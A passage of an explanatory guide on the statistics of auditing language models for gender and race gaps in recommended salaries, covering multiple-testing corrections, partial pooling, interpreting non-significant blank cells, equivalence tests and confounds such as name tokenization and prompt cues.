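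Their Bonferroni correction counted only the pairs within a persona type, at most six, although they tested each pair in 18 subjects and on four models. In another experiment, where the models graded answers from male and female users, the researchers considered a correction unnecessary because there was only one pair of personas. But 18 subjects, four models and two kinds of answer (right and wrong) make 144 tests, so about seven false positives would be expected. However, the model accepted women's answers more often than men's in every significant result, and that consistency is hard to explain by chance.

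The researchers then combined the personas with the highest average salaries into a "Male Asian expatriate" and those with the lowest into a "Female Hispanic refugee". New answers for these two differed significantly in 35 of 40 comparisons. Testing the extremes on new answers is legitimate and avoids the false positives that come from choosing and testing on the same data. However, the result does not measure a gender gap, because the two personas also differ in ethnicity and migrant status.

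### Pooled estimates and overall tests

An auditor who wants to know whether a model favours men in general can run one test instead of 28. The auditor expresses each salary as a percentage of the average for its occupation, then averages these percentages across occupations to get one figure per name. In the audit by Nghiem and colleagues, this would leave 160 figures for men's names and 160 for women's, which an ordinary t-test can compare. A single test needs no correction for multiple testing, and reusing names across occupations is not a problem because each name contributes only one figure.

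An overall test checks whether there is a gap anywhere among the groups. Nghiem and colleagues used one such test, analysis of variance, to compare the eight race-gender groups within each occupation, in place of 28 pairwise comparisons. Without biographies, the differences were significant in 9 occupations for GPT-3.5 and 10 for Llama 3. A significant result does not show which groups differ.

### Partial pooling

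A multilevel model, also called a mixed model, can estimate the gaps in all occupations together. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012) recommended this approach in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons*. The model moves each estimate towards the average of all of them, and moves noisy estimates furthest. This is called partial pooling, or shrinkage. Classical corrections leave the estimates unchanged but require stronger evidence to call a gap significant.

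The amount of shrinkage depends on τ, the standard deviation of the true gaps between occupations:

weight = τ² / (τ² + standard error²)

new estimate = average gap + weight × (original estimate − average gap)

In an invented audit of five occupations, each estimated gap has a standard error of 1%, and a positive gap means higher salaries for men. The five estimates average 1.0% and have a variance of 1.25. Sampling noise accounts for 1.00 of that variance, which leaves 0.25 for real differences between occupations. The weight is therefore 0.25/1.25, or 0.2.

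| Occupation | Separate estimate | 95% interval | Partially pooled estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 2.5% | 0.5% to 4.5% | 1.3% | 0.1% to 2.5% |
| Teacher | 1.5% | −0.5% to 3.5% | 1.1% | −0.1% to 2.3% |
| Attorney | 1.0% | −1.0% to 3.0% | 1.0% | −0.2% to 2.2% |
| Painter | 0.5% | −1.5% to 2.5% | 0.9% | −0.3% to 2.1% |
| Poet | −0.5% | −2.5% to 1.5% | 0.7% | −0.5% to 1.9% |

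The separate estimates suggest a large gap favouring men among nurses and a small gap favouring women among poets. After partial pooling, the nurses' gap is about half as large, and the best estimate for poets favours men. The pooled intervals are narrower because each estimate also uses data from the other occupations. They should be somewhat wider than the table shows, though, because five occupations give only a rough estimate of τ.

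The calculation also assumes that the errors in the five estimates are independent. If every occupation uses the same names, a set of names that happens to receive low salaries lowers all five estimates, and moving them towards their average does not correct that. The auditor can include a name effect, for example with `log(salary) ~ woman + (1 | name) + (1 + woman | occupation)` in lme4. The logarithm expresses the gaps roughly as percentages, so surgeons' high salaries do not dominate.

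Partial pooling works badly for an occupation that is unlike the others. GPT-3.5 showed an 8.0% gap in favour of Hispanic women as rappers, while most of the significant gaps in that audit were below 2%. A standard multilevel model would treat part of the 8.0% as noise, even if GPT-3.5 really does treat rappers differently. Auditors can reduce this problem by adding information about the occupations to the multilevel model, such as the share of women in each.

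### When gaps change direction

Gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Suppose a model recommends salaries 3% higher for men in three occupations and 3% higher for women in three others, and the estimates are independent, each with a standard error of 1%. The average gap is zero. An overall test that adds up the squared t-statistics gives 6 × 3² = 54, compared with about 6 expected if there were no gaps, and the p-value is below one in a billion.

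Published results show a similar pattern. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, audited models that accept images and text. They used eight photographs for each of six occupations and edited only the faces to make ten versions of each photograph, one for each combination of five racial groups and two genders. They then asked the models for a salary for each pairing of the 480 images with 50 biographies, 24,000 combinations in all. The table gives some of their p-values.

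| Occupation | Race, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gender, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gender, Llama 3.2 90B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 0.478 | 0.075 | 0.121 |
| Cook | <0.001 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Doctor | 0.942 | 0.286 | 0.625 |
| Lawyer | 0.808 | 0.013 | 0.137 |
| Nurse | 0.008 | 0.988 | 0.143 |
| Teacher | 0.020 | 0.123 | 0.355 |
| All six pooled | 0.470 | 0.082 | 0.133 |

Race had a significant effect on the salaries Gemini recommended for cooks, nurses and teachers, but the pooled test found no significant effect. Chen and colleagues point out that gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in a pooled test. They also mention extreme values. A few very high recommendations, such as those for CEOs, can add enough noise to a pooled average in dollars to hide a consistent difference among cooks.

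The results by occupation also need a correction. Chen and colleagues tested three models, including GPT-5, which gives 18 tests for race and 18 for gender. Ten of the race tests are significant at the 5% level. Five remain significant after the Holm correction and eight after Benjamini–Hochberg. Three of the gender tests are significant, but only the result for cooks under Llama remains so after either correction.

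Even the corrected results may overstate significance because of pseudoreplication, which means treating related answers as independent. The researchers grouped answers that shared both a photograph and a biography, but each edited face also appears with 50 different biographies. Each occupation has only eight faces for each combination of race and gender.

Pooling can also hide differences between models. Abeliuk and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini's employment advice was 0.48 standard deviations more positive for users whose names suggested high social status, while Qwen-2.5's was 0.37 standard deviations more positive for users with low-status names. Averaging the two models would show almost no effect.

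### Whether to correct at all

Some statisticians object to routine correction. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued in *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons* (1990) that reducing false positives means missing more real effects, and that researchers should not penalise themselves for exploring their data. This objection is especially strong in a bias audit, where a missed gap may affect thousands of people and a false alarm may require only a second test. Gelman, Hill and Yajima add that true effects are rarely exactly zero, so guarding against false claims of a nonzero gap has little value.

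Corrections also make the evidence about one occupation depend on how many others the auditor tested. In the list of ten, the result for nurses has a p-value of 0.0008. If the auditor added 90 occupations with no gap, the Bonferroni threshold would fall to 0.0005 and the result for nurses would no longer be significant, even though their salaries had not changed. A company that audits its own model could hide an unwelcome result by adding occupations in this way.

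These objections are good reasons to publish every estimate with its ordinary confidence interval, whatever correction the auditor uses. They do not justify picking the most extreme result out of 28 occupations and reporting its uncorrected p-value as if it were the only test. A p-value loses its usual meaning when the result was chosen for being extreme, and the gap is probably exaggerated too. Auditors can prevent most of the manipulation by publishing the list of occupations and the planned claims before they collect any answers.

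Auditors of language models can often collect new data more easily than epidemiologists, sometimes within hours. They can therefore screen all the occupations at the ordinary 5% threshold and then test the significant ones again with new names. If no occupation had a true gap and the two sets of names were independent, 28 occupations would produce 0.07 false positives on average after both rounds, instead of 1.4. The second round also gives an estimate of each retested gap that isn't inflated by having selected the significant results. The main limitation is the supply of names, since an auditor who reuses the first set would probably reproduce the same false positives.

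## Blank cells and results that are not significant

Many audits print a gap only if it is significant, so readers have to guess at the rest. Nghiem and colleagues' full results table compares seven race-gender groups with White men in 28 occupations for two models, which makes 392 cells. Of these, 226 contain a percentage (107 for GPT-3.5 and 119 for Llama 3). The other 166 contain only a dash, which according to the caption means no statistically significant difference.

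### What a blank can hide

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner's *Beyond “non-significant” results* gives two reasons for a non-significant result. Either there is no meaningful difference, or there is one that the study could not detect reliably because the sample was small or the data varied a lot. A blank cell in a salary table can therefore mean no gap, a gap too small to matter, or a large gap that the audit measured imprecisely.

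Every group in a row of this table has 40 names and the same 20 biographies, and the regression estimates one residual variance for the whole row. All seven gaps in a row therefore have the same standard error and the same threshold for significance. The table prints only the gaps above that threshold, so a blank gap must be smaller, in either direction, than the smallest printed gap in its row.

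For paralegals under GPT-3.5, the smallest printed gap is 0.2%. Allowing for rounding, the two blank cells in that row represent estimates below 0.25%, or about $165 a year. For rappers, the smallest printed gap is 5.4%, so each of the four blank cells could represent a difference of up to about $4,200.

The row for DJs under Llama 3 has no printed gaps, but another result in the paper limits how large the missing ones can be. When Nghiem and colleagues compared all the women's names with all the men's, Llama 3 recommended salaries 0.13% higher for women as DJs, and the difference was significant. That comparison has four times as many names on each side as a single group's, so its standard error is about half as large. The significance threshold for a single group can then be no higher than about 0.27%, and the estimates for all seven blank cells are smaller than that.

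These limits apply to the estimated gaps, but the true gaps could be larger. A 95% interval extends one threshold to each side of the estimate, so the interval for a blank cell can reach almost twice the threshold, or about 0.5% for the paralegals and 11% for the rappers.

In other tables, a blank can mean that the model refused to name a salary, or gave a range or a paragraph that the auditor's software could not read. Data are missing for such a cell, whereas a cell left blank because its result was not significant is based on a full set of salaries. Missing answers can also create a gap. Suppose a model would give $90,000 to half the candidates of each gender and $110,000 to the other half, but one in five of the higher answers for women is a range that the software cannot read. The average of the readable answers is $100,000 for men and $98,889 for women, a gap of 1.1% caused entirely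 by the lost answers. Auditors should therefore use different symbols for the two kinds of blank and report the number of unusable answers for each group.

### False positives among the printed gaps

If none of the 392 comparisons had a true gap, a valid test at the 5% threshold would produce about 20 significant results on average (392 × 0.05). The table has 226, so false positives should make up at most about 9% of the printed gaps.

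The blanks lower this limit further. When a comparison has no true gap, a valid test leaves its cell blank 95% of the time. There are only 166 blanks, so at most about 175 comparisons (166/0.95) have no true gap. These would produce at most about 9 false positives, or 4% of the printed gaps.

Both limits depend on the p-values being valid, which is doubtful because the regression does not include a name effect. In the earlier example, with a standard deviation of 1% between names, this omission raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 18%. The same increase here would raise the first limit from 9% to 31%.

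False positives can also occur together, because all seven comparisons in each row use the same White men's salaries. All seven gaps are negative in three rows: dietitians under GPT-3.5, and physicians and surgeons under Llama 3. Each of these rows could show a separate finding for each of the seven groups, or a single finding that the 40 White men's names received unusually high salaries in that occupation.

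### Why blanks are not zeros

Researchers often treat a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, almost all of which based that conclusion on a non-significant test. Fitzgerald (2024), in *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, re-examined 135 claims of no effect from 81 articles in leading economics journals. Between 36% and 63% of the estimates behind those claims failed even lenient tests of whether the effect was close to zero.

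At least some of the blank cells in the salary table's row for fashion models under GPT-3.5 must stand for gaps that aren't zero. Black, Hispanic and Asian women received 4.2%, 4.9% and 5.2% more than White men, and the other four cells are blank. If those four gaps were all zero, women's names would average (0 + 4.2 + 4.9 + 5.2)/4, or 3.6%, more than men's. The significance threshold for comparing all women with all men is about half of the threshold for a single group, so it is at most about 2.1% (half of 4.2%). A gap of 3.6% would therefore have been significant, but Nghiem and colleagues found no significant gap in favour of women in this case.

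The blank gaps must therefore average more than 1% in size. Either White women received less than White men, or some of the other groups of men received more. A reader who filled the blanks with zeros would conclude that GPT-3.5 favoured women as fashion models, but the full data do not show this.

### Averages of the printed gaps

Another mistake is to leave out the blank cells and average the rest. In the experiment without biographies, Nghiem and colleagues give Llama 3's average gender gap as 3.75%, ignoring direction. A later table in the same paper gives 0.42% for the same model and experiment. Both figures are correct, but they cover different occupations.

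The 3.75% is the average over the 12 occupations with a significant gap. The 0.42% covers the 16 occupations for which the researchers had American pay statistics for men and women, whether or not the gap was significant. Only five occupations are in both sets.

| Occupations | Number | Average size of gap |
|---|---|---|
| Significant, no pay statistics | 7 | 5.7% |
| Significant, with pay statistics | 5 | 1.1% |
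| Not significant, with pay statistics | 11 | about 0.13% |
| Not significant, no pay statistics | 5 | not reported |

The two largest gaps, 14.0% for surgeons and 9.9% for composers, are in the first row of this table, so the smaller average excludes them. The larger average excludes 16 occupations because their gaps were not significant. If the five unreported gaps are similar to the other non-significant ones, the average over all 28 occupations is about 1.7%, and half of that comes from surgeons and composers. The paper does not report this average.

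The corresponding figures for GPT-3.5 are 1.13% over the four occupations with significant gaps and 0.14% over the 16 with pay statistics. Llama 3's gap is about three times as large by either measure, so the choice of measure greatly changes the size of the gap but not the ranking of the models.

Medical researchers call a related practice outcome reporting bias. *Application and investigation of a bound for outcome reporting bias* cites a definition of it as selecting some of the recorded variables for publication. Selecting significant results also inflates the average reported gap, as explained above for small audits. Nghiem and colleagues at least mark the missing cells, so readers can see how many tests they ran. An audit that listed only the significant occupations would hide the number of tests as well as the missing results.

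### Counts of significant occupations

Counting the printed cells avoids averaging, but it ignores the size of the gaps and can make a model with smaller gaps look more biased. GPT-3.5 gave White women significantly lower salaries than White men in 19 occupations, and Llama 3 did so in 16, but those significant gaps average 0.8% for GPT-3.5 and 1.8% for Llama 3.

The number of significant occupations depends on precision as well as on the size of the gaps. Suppose two models both recommend salaries 1% lower for women in each of 28 occupations. If the standard error is 0.3% for one model and 0.6% for the other, the auditor can expect about 26 significant occupations for the first and 11 for the second. The second model looks less biased only because its answers vary more. Using fewer names also increases the standard error, so an auditor could make any model look less biased that way.

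McKenzie and Brennan (2019) write in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter of the Cochrane Handbook for reviewers of medical research, that counting significant results has "serious limitations" and is an unacceptable way to combine studies. Counts are somewhat safer for comparing two groups under the same model in this table, because both groups have the same threshold in every row. GPT-3.5 gave Black women significantly less than White men in six occupations, but gave Black men significantly less than White men in only one, and unequal precision cannot explain that difference. The counts still don't measure how large the gaps are.

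### When one gap is significant and another is not

GPT-3.5 recommended dentist salaries 0.6% higher for Hispanic men than for White men. The cell for Hispanic women is blank, but their gap could still be 0.5%, almost the same as the men's. The blank therefore doesn't show that the model favours Hispanic men but not Hispanic women.

Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern described this mistake in a 2006 article, *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" Is Not Itself Statistically Significant*. In a salary version of their argument, a model recommends 2.5% less for women as nurses and 1.0% less as teachers, and each estimate has a standard error of 1%. The gap for nurses is significant (p = 0.01) and the gap for teachers is not (p = 0.32). The difference between the gaps is 1.5%. If the estimates are independent, this difference has a standard error of √(1² + 1²), or 1.41%, and a p-value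 of 0.29, so the audit has not shown that the gap differs between the two occupations.

Very different p-values can be compatible with the same true gap. Gelman (2019), in *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052*, compares a p-value of 0.2, which almost nobody would call significant, with one of 0.005, which many would call strong evidence. The corresponding estimates are 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero. If two identical experiments produced these estimates, the difference between them would be only 1.1 times its own standard error, so the same experiment could easily produce either result.

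To test whether salaries differ between two groups in the same occupation, the auditor can compare them directly, leaving White men out. In the table by Nghiem and colleagues, this comparison has the same standard error as the printed gaps, so a difference is significant if it is larger than the row's threshold. For dentists under GPT-3.5, that threshold is at most 0.65%. Black men in that row received 2.2% more than White men, while the cell for White women is blank, which means their gap cannot be above 0.65%. The difference between Black men and White women is therefore at least 1.5%, which is significant by the paper's own test. The difference between Hispanic men and Hispanic women could be anywhere from zero to 1.3%, so we cannot tell whether it is significant without the unpublished estimate.

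Comparing gaps between two occupations takes another step, because the same names usually appear in both. The auditor converts the salaries to percentages as in the pooled test above, subtracts each name's figure for one occupation from its figure for the other, and uses a t-test to compare these differences for men's names with those for women's names. This accounts for the shared names. In the nurse and teacher example, a correlation of 0.5 between the two estimated gaps would lower the standard error of the difference from 1.41% to 1% and the p-value from 0.29 to 0.13. The same method can compare two models.

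### Averages of absolute gaps

Even if a report prints every estimate, ignoring their signs can make random error look like bias. Auditors often average absolute gaps so that gaps in favour of men do not cancel gaps in favour of women, but this also keeps random errors from cancelling. If there is no true gap and the estimates follow a bell curve, the average absolute estimate is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard errors.

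In a hypothetical audit of 28 occupations where each occupation's salary gap has a standard error of 0.6%, a model that treats men and women identically would still show an average absolute gap of about 0.48% by chance. Testing more names would reduce this figure, but adding occupations would not. Of two equally unbiased models, the one tested on fewer names would therefore appear more biased.

In the breakdown of Llama 3's results, the reported gaps for the 11 non-significant occupations average 0.13%. Noise alone would produce that average if the standard error were about 0.16%, so the average is not evidence of a real gap in any of them.

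The difference between the highest-paid and lowest-paid groups has the same weakness. With eight groups and no true differences, the highest and lowest averages would differ by about twice the standard error of a gap between two groups. When salaries are reported to vary "by up to" some percentage between groups, that percentage always includes some of this noise.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six such summaries, including the average absolute deviation and the difference between the highest and lowest group. They studied differences in a model's accuracy between groups, but the argument applies equally to salaries. All six summaries overstated the true differences in simulations, most of all when the groups were small. For the variance of the group results, they give the exact size of the error:

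expected variance of the estimates = true variance + average squared standard error

The correction subtracts the average squared standard error from the observed variance and replaces a negative result with zero. Lum and colleagues trace this formula to 1954 work by the statistician William Cochran. The partial-pooling example above used the same subtraction to find how much the true gaps varied between occupations.

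An auditor can correct the typical size of a gap in a similar way, by averaging the squared estimates, subtracting the average squared standard error and taking the square root. In the partial-pooling example, the five separate estimates have an average absolute value of 1.2%, and their squares average 2.0. Subtracting 1.0 for the standard error of 1% leaves 1.0, and the square root gives a typical gap of 1.0%.

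A confidence interval for the corrected figure needs more than an ordinary bootstrap, which adds noise to estimates that are already noisy. Each resampled estimate has nearly twice the original sampling variance, so subtracting the squared standard error once is not enough. In 1,000 simulations of 100 groups with identical true accuracy, Lum and colleagues found that the 95% bootstrap intervals never included the true variance of zero, even with the single correction applied to every resample. Their "double-corrected" intervals, which remove both sources of noise, included it more than 99% of the time. When the groups did differ, the double-corrected intervals included the true variance 93% to 95% of the time, compared with 60% to 68% for the single correction.

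Another test of the method used a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Without the correction, the share of high earners it correctly identified seemed to differ clearly between racial groups and between age groups. With the correction, the intervals for these differences included zero, so the data were consistent with equal performance but did not establish it.

### Testing whether a gap is small

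To claim that there is no gap, an auditor needs evidence that any gap is small. No statistical test can show that a difference is exactly zero, as *Making 'null effects' informative* explains, but an equivalence test can show that it is smaller than a chosen margin. For example, researchers have used a margin of 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale for back pain, the smallest change that patients described as feeling slightly better.

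The usual method is a pair of one-sided tests. With a margin of 1%, one test checks whether the true gap is above −1% and the other whether it is below 1%. The auditor concludes that the gap is within the margin only if both are significant at the 5% level. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies between −1% and 1%. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test uses only one end of it.

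Suppose an audit estimates a gap of 0.4%. If the standard error is 0.6%, the estimate is one standard error below the upper margin of 1%, since (1 − 0.4)/0.6 = 1. The p-value for that test is 0.16, so the audit has not ruled out a gap of 1% or more. If the standard error is 0.3%, the estimate is two standard errors below the upper margin. The p-value is then 0.02 for the upper margin and far smaller for the lower one, so the auditor can conclude that the gap is within 1%. Neither estimate is significantly different from zero, so both would be blank in a table that prints only significant gaps.

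Lakens distinguishes four outcomes of combining an equivalence test with an ordinary significance test. The table gives an invented example of each, with an equivalence margin of 1%.

| Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.6% | −0.8% to 1.6% | −0.6% to 1.4% | Inconclusive |
| 0.4% | 0.3% | −0.2% to 1.0% | −0.1% to 0.9% | No significant gap, and any gap is within the margin |
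| 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.2% to 0.6% | 0.2% to 0.6% | A gap, but within the margin |
| 1.5% | 0.4% | 0.7% to 2.3% | 0.8% to 2.2% | A gap that may exceed the margin |

Equivalence tests need somewhat larger samples than tests for a gap. By Lakens's formula, showing that a gap is within 1% takes about 429 names per group if the true gap is zero and the names' averages have a standard deviation of 5%. Detecting a 1% gap with the same power takes about 390. If the true gap is 0.4%, the equivalence test needs about 860 names per group, because the gap is closer to the margin. With 40 names per group, the 90% interval would be wider than the range from −1% to 1%, so no estimate could pass the test.

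The auditor should choose the margin before seeing the results. *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) explains that a small margin leaves the test with little power, while a large one makes a finding of equivalence meaningless. An auditor who already knows that the interval ends at 0.9% can guarantee a pass by choosing 1%. Lakens suggests that researchers with no other basis for a margin use the smallest effect their sample can reliably test. That is a poor rule for a bias audit because the least precise audits would get the widest margins. With 40 names per group, the margin in this example would be about 3.3%.

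At least 51 of the 166 blank cells in the table by Nghiem and colleagues would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 1%. The 90% interval for a blank cell can't extend beyond about 1.84 times the smallest printed gap in its row. If that gap is 0.4% or less, the interval must lie within 1% of zero, even after allowing for rounding. This covers 44 blanks, and the seven for DJs under Llama 3 also qualify. If the missing name effect means that the true standard errors are twice as large, 30 of the 51 still qualify. The published table is not precise enough to show whether the other 115 blanks are within the margin. The economist Abadie argues more generally that non-significant results can be highly informative when the dataset is large.

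### Recovering an average from a table with blanks

Researchers who combine published studies often face the same problem and handle it in several ways. *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, a review of risk factors for extremism, ran its analysis once without an unreported result and once with it set to zero. The average may be too large if the result is left out and too small if it is set to zero. The protocol for another review, *Is radicalization a family issue?*, assumes that an unreported effect lies between zero and the smallest significant one. *Verbal learning and hippocampal dysfunction in schizophrenia* used a method called MetaNSUE because it can include effects known only to be non-significant.

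The first two approaches give different averages for the salary table. White women's 19 printed gaps under GPT-3.5 average −0.80%. With the nine blanks set to zero, the average over all 28 occupations is −0.54%.

The limits from each row give a range for the average gap. The second protocol's rule needs a small change here, because a blank gap could lie on either side of zero. If all nine blanks were as negative as their rows allow, the average would be −1.1%, and if they were all as positive as possible, it would be almost exactly zero. Most of this uncertainty comes from rappers and fashion models. Without those two occupations, the average must be between about −0.8% and −0.4%, so GPT-3.5 recommended lower salaries for these White women's names on average, whatever the remaining blanks contain.

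A reader can sometimes estimate a single blank cell. In the row for dietitians under Llama 3, only the cell for White women is blank, and the paper separately reports that women's names received 0.30% less than men's overall. Working backwards from that figure and the other six gaps gives about −0.3% for White women, though this could be off by 0.3 percentage points in either direction because the published figures are rounded. From the row alone, a reader could tell only that the gap was between −1.6% and 1.6%.

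### The same row with estimates and intervals

This reconstruction would be unnecessary if auditors printed every estimate with its interval. The next table covers dentists under GPT-3.5, where White men's average salary was $127,866. The third column gives the widest 95% interval compatible with the published row. The last column shows what a complete report could look like, using an invented standard error of 0.26% and invented estimates for the four blank cells.

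| Group | Published gap | Widest possible 95% interval | Illustrative full report |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | blank | −1.3% to 1.3% | −0.3% (−0.8% to 0.2%) |
| Black men | 2.2% | 1.5% to 2.9% | 2.2% (1.7% to 2.7%) |
| Black women | 1.5% | 0.8% to 2.2% | 1.5% (1.0% to 2.0%) |
| Hispanic men | 0.6% | 0% to 1.3% | 0.6% (0.1% to 1.1%) |
| Hispanic women | blank | −1.3% to 1.3% | 0.4% (−0.1% to 0.9%) |
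| Asian men | blank | −1.3% to 1.3% | 0.0% (−0.5% to 0.5%) |
| Asian women | blank | −1.3% to 1.3% | −0.4% (−0.9% to 0.1%) |

The last column shows similar results for Hispanic men and women, although only one is significant. The intervals in both columns are based on the paper's regression, and they would be wider if that regression included a name effect.

*Viewing systematic reviews and meta-analysis in social research through different lenses* notes that studies sometimes report a result only as "not significant", without even giving its direction. Reporting guidelines in medicine and psychology aim to prevent this. A salary audit with hundreds of cells can put a chart of the intervals in the main text and the full figures in a data file, with the significant ones in bold or shaded. The file should give the number of names, biographies and usable answers for each cell, so readers can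 run their own tests.

Each table should also state which group is the reference and what a minus sign means. In Nghiem and colleagues' experiment without biographies, the text and the charts give opposite directions for all four of GPT-3.5's significant gender gaps. If the charts are right, GPT-3.5 recommended lower salaries for women as attorneys and physicians both with and without biographies, and the reversal described earlier did not happen. The charted gender gaps also appear to be percentages of the women's average, although the paper's formula for the experiment with biographies uses the men's. Llama 3's 14.0% gap for surgeons would be 12.3% with men as the reference group.

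## Finding out what caused the difference

Even with enough names, a suitable test and a correction for multiple testing, an audit may not show that gender or race caused the gap. The two sets of prompts may differ in more than the intended cue, or the auditor may have run them under different conditions. The checks below address these other possible causes, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest.

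### What else a name signals

A first name carries information about age, class and nationality as well as gender. Most American women called Judith were born before 1960, and most called Madison after 1990. A model may recommend a higher salary for Judith because older candidates tend to earn more. *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity* (Crabtree et al., 2023) provides a dataset of the race, income, education and citizenship that survey respondents associated with each name. An auditor can use it to choose Black and White names that people associate with similar incomes.

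A name that people associate with a group may still be a weak cue for a model. Keita and colleagues gave four models only an honorific and a name and asked for the candidate's race or ethnicity. The models identified Arab names in 93.5% of answers, Black names in 45.8% and White names in 30.4%. Most of the other answers were that the group could not be determined. An audit with weak cues may therefore understate how differently a model treats candidates whose group is obvious.

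Names also differ in how often they appear in a model's training text. Tokenizers usually keep a common name as one token and split a rare one into several. In *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023), An and Rudinger found that the number of tokens in a name affected models' answers to questions about social situations, separately from the name's demographic associations.

In a hypothetical example, a model recommends $100,000 for any name that is a single token and $98,000 for any longer name, regardless of gender. If 80% of the men's names and 40% of the women's names are single tokens, the average is $99,600 for men and $98,800 for women. The audit reports a gap of 0.8%, even though gender itself has no effect.

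The auditor can prevent this by counting tokens with the model's own tokenizer and choosing lists of men's and women's names with matching counts. Alternatively, the auditor can include token count alongside gender in a regression. The regression cannot separate the two effects if nearly all the men's names are short and nearly all the women's are long, because the data contain almost no long men's names or short women's names.

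### A repeat-prompt baseline

A repeat-prompt baseline measures how much two answers to the same prompt differ. It is especially useful for measures that would not be zero even if gender made no difference, such as the overlap between two lists.

Keita and colleagues asked each model for a salary and ten suitable job titles. They compared the top five titles for the male and female versions of each résumé by dividing the number of shared titles by the number of distinct titles in the two lists. For the ordinary recruiter role, this overlap averaged 0.13 to 0.37, depending on the model. Such low overlap might suggest that the models steer men and women towards different jobs.

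A small experiment with GPT-4o-mini and eight résumés suggests otherwise. The overlap was 0.517 between two lists from the same prompt and 0.527 between lists for a man and a woman, so changing the gender made no more difference than repeating the prompt. The experiment is too small to settle the question for the other four models, but it shows that an overlap of 0.4 or 0.5 means little without a baseline from repeated prompts.

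Repeats can also reveal a change in the model or its settings during the audit. In the same study, the Llama salaries for Native American and White versions in the senior role came from a second run. Their median was $66,200, compared with $108,000 for the other four groups. As a result, Asian women came out $22,210 ahead of Native American women, a significant difference that Keita and colleagues attribute to how they produced the answers rather than to race. An auditor can avoid this by sending the prompts for all groups in random order. If a second run is unavoidable, repeating some prompts from the first will show whether salaries have shifted overall.

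### Comparing men's names with men's names

A placebo comparison applies the audit's method to two groups that should not differ. The simplest version splits the names of one gender into random halves.

Suppose an auditor has 40 men's names and 40 women's names, with 25 answers for each name. As in the earlier examples, the standard deviation is 3% between names and 5% between repeats. The women's names receive salaries 2.1% lower on average. The auditor sets aside the women's names, splits the men's names at random into two groups of 20, and calculates the gap between the groups, using a computer to repeat this 1,000 times.

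The variance of one name's average is 9 + 25/25, or 10, so the placebo gaps have a standard deviation of √(10 × 2/20), or 1.0%. Each half has 20 names, while each real group has 40, which makes the placebo gaps too large by a factor of √2. Dividing by √2 gives the correct standard error, 0.71%. After this adjustment, about 3 of the 1,000 placebo gaps would be at least as large as 2.1% in either direction.

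The same splits can show that a test is faulty, even before the auditor knows why. If the auditor treats the 500 answers in each half as independent, they will calculate a standard error of 0.37% instead of 1.0%. The test will then find a significant difference between the two groups of men in about 47% of the splits, whereas a valid test would do so in about 5%.

Comparing random halves of the men's list cannot detect a systematic difference between the men's and women's names, such as the women's names sounding younger, because both halves have about the same average age. The auditor can instead split the men's names by the suspected cause. Suppose men's names that sound ten years younger receive 1.5% less, and the women's names sound ten years younger than the men's on average. If age affects women's names in the same way, it accounts for 1.5 percentage points of the 2.1-point gap.

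### Other names and other cues

Testing a new list of names shows whether the gap depends on the first list, but not whether it depends on using names at all. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four ways to signal a user's race or gender. They used a first name, an earlier conversation or an explicit statement, and for race they also rewrote the prompts in African American English. In the salary prompts, a user described a job offer and asked what starting salary to request. The researchers sent 14.8 million prompts about salaries, health and law to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo2 7B and GPT-5.2.

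For salary advice, changing the cue reversed the direction of both the race gap and the gender gap in all three models. A reversal here means that two cues gave gaps in opposite directions and their 95% intervals did not overlap. Across all three subjects, the direction of the gap from a single cue differed from the direction given by most cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender.

These results are less damaging for name-based audits than they first appear, because the results for names rarely differed from the majority on race and never did on gender. Some reversals may also involve very small gaps. With up to a million prompts per cue, the intervals are narrow enough that even a tiny gap can be significant, and the race gaps for names were mostly close to zero.

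Tonneau and colleagues used three lists of names with little overlap. For each prompt, they measured how far adding a name moved the answer, and these shifts correlated at about 0.99 between lists. The shifts for Black and White names also correlated at about 0.99, so adding any name seems to move the answers in much the same way. The agreement between lists is therefore weak evidence that all three would produce the same race gap.

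They also asked the models to infer the user's race. OLMo2 never inferred from the dialect that a user was Black, yet the dialect changed its average answers by 4% to 8%. The vocabulary or grammar may have caused this change without any inference about race. GPT-5.2's salary figures differed by $1,239 when grouped by the race the model inferred, but by only $238 when grouped by the race the cue was meant to signal. The researchers acknowledge that a model's answer about a user's race is an imperfect guide to what influenced its salary figure.

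Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting results for each cue separately, along with the range across cues. That seems right, because an average over a name, a dialect and a stated identity does not describe any prompt a model would receive.

### Rewording the prompt

An auditor should also check whether the gap persists when the instructions change. Keita and colleagues gave the model the full résumé each time, but asked it to base the salary on the name only, on the name and pronouns, or on the entire profile. The table shows the results for the ordinary recruiter role, as a percentage of the female mean.

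| Model | Name only | Name and pronouns | Entire profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.9% | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek | 4.5% | 4.8% | 2.3% |
| Llama | 1.3% | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| Mistral | 4.3% | 4.4% | 2.1% |

The wording changed the size of the gap considerably, but every gap favoured men, including those in the senior role. Only Llama's 0.4% gap was not statistically significant. The researchers treat the name-only request as a stress test, because telling a model to base a salary on a name may encourage it to use the name more than it otherwise would.

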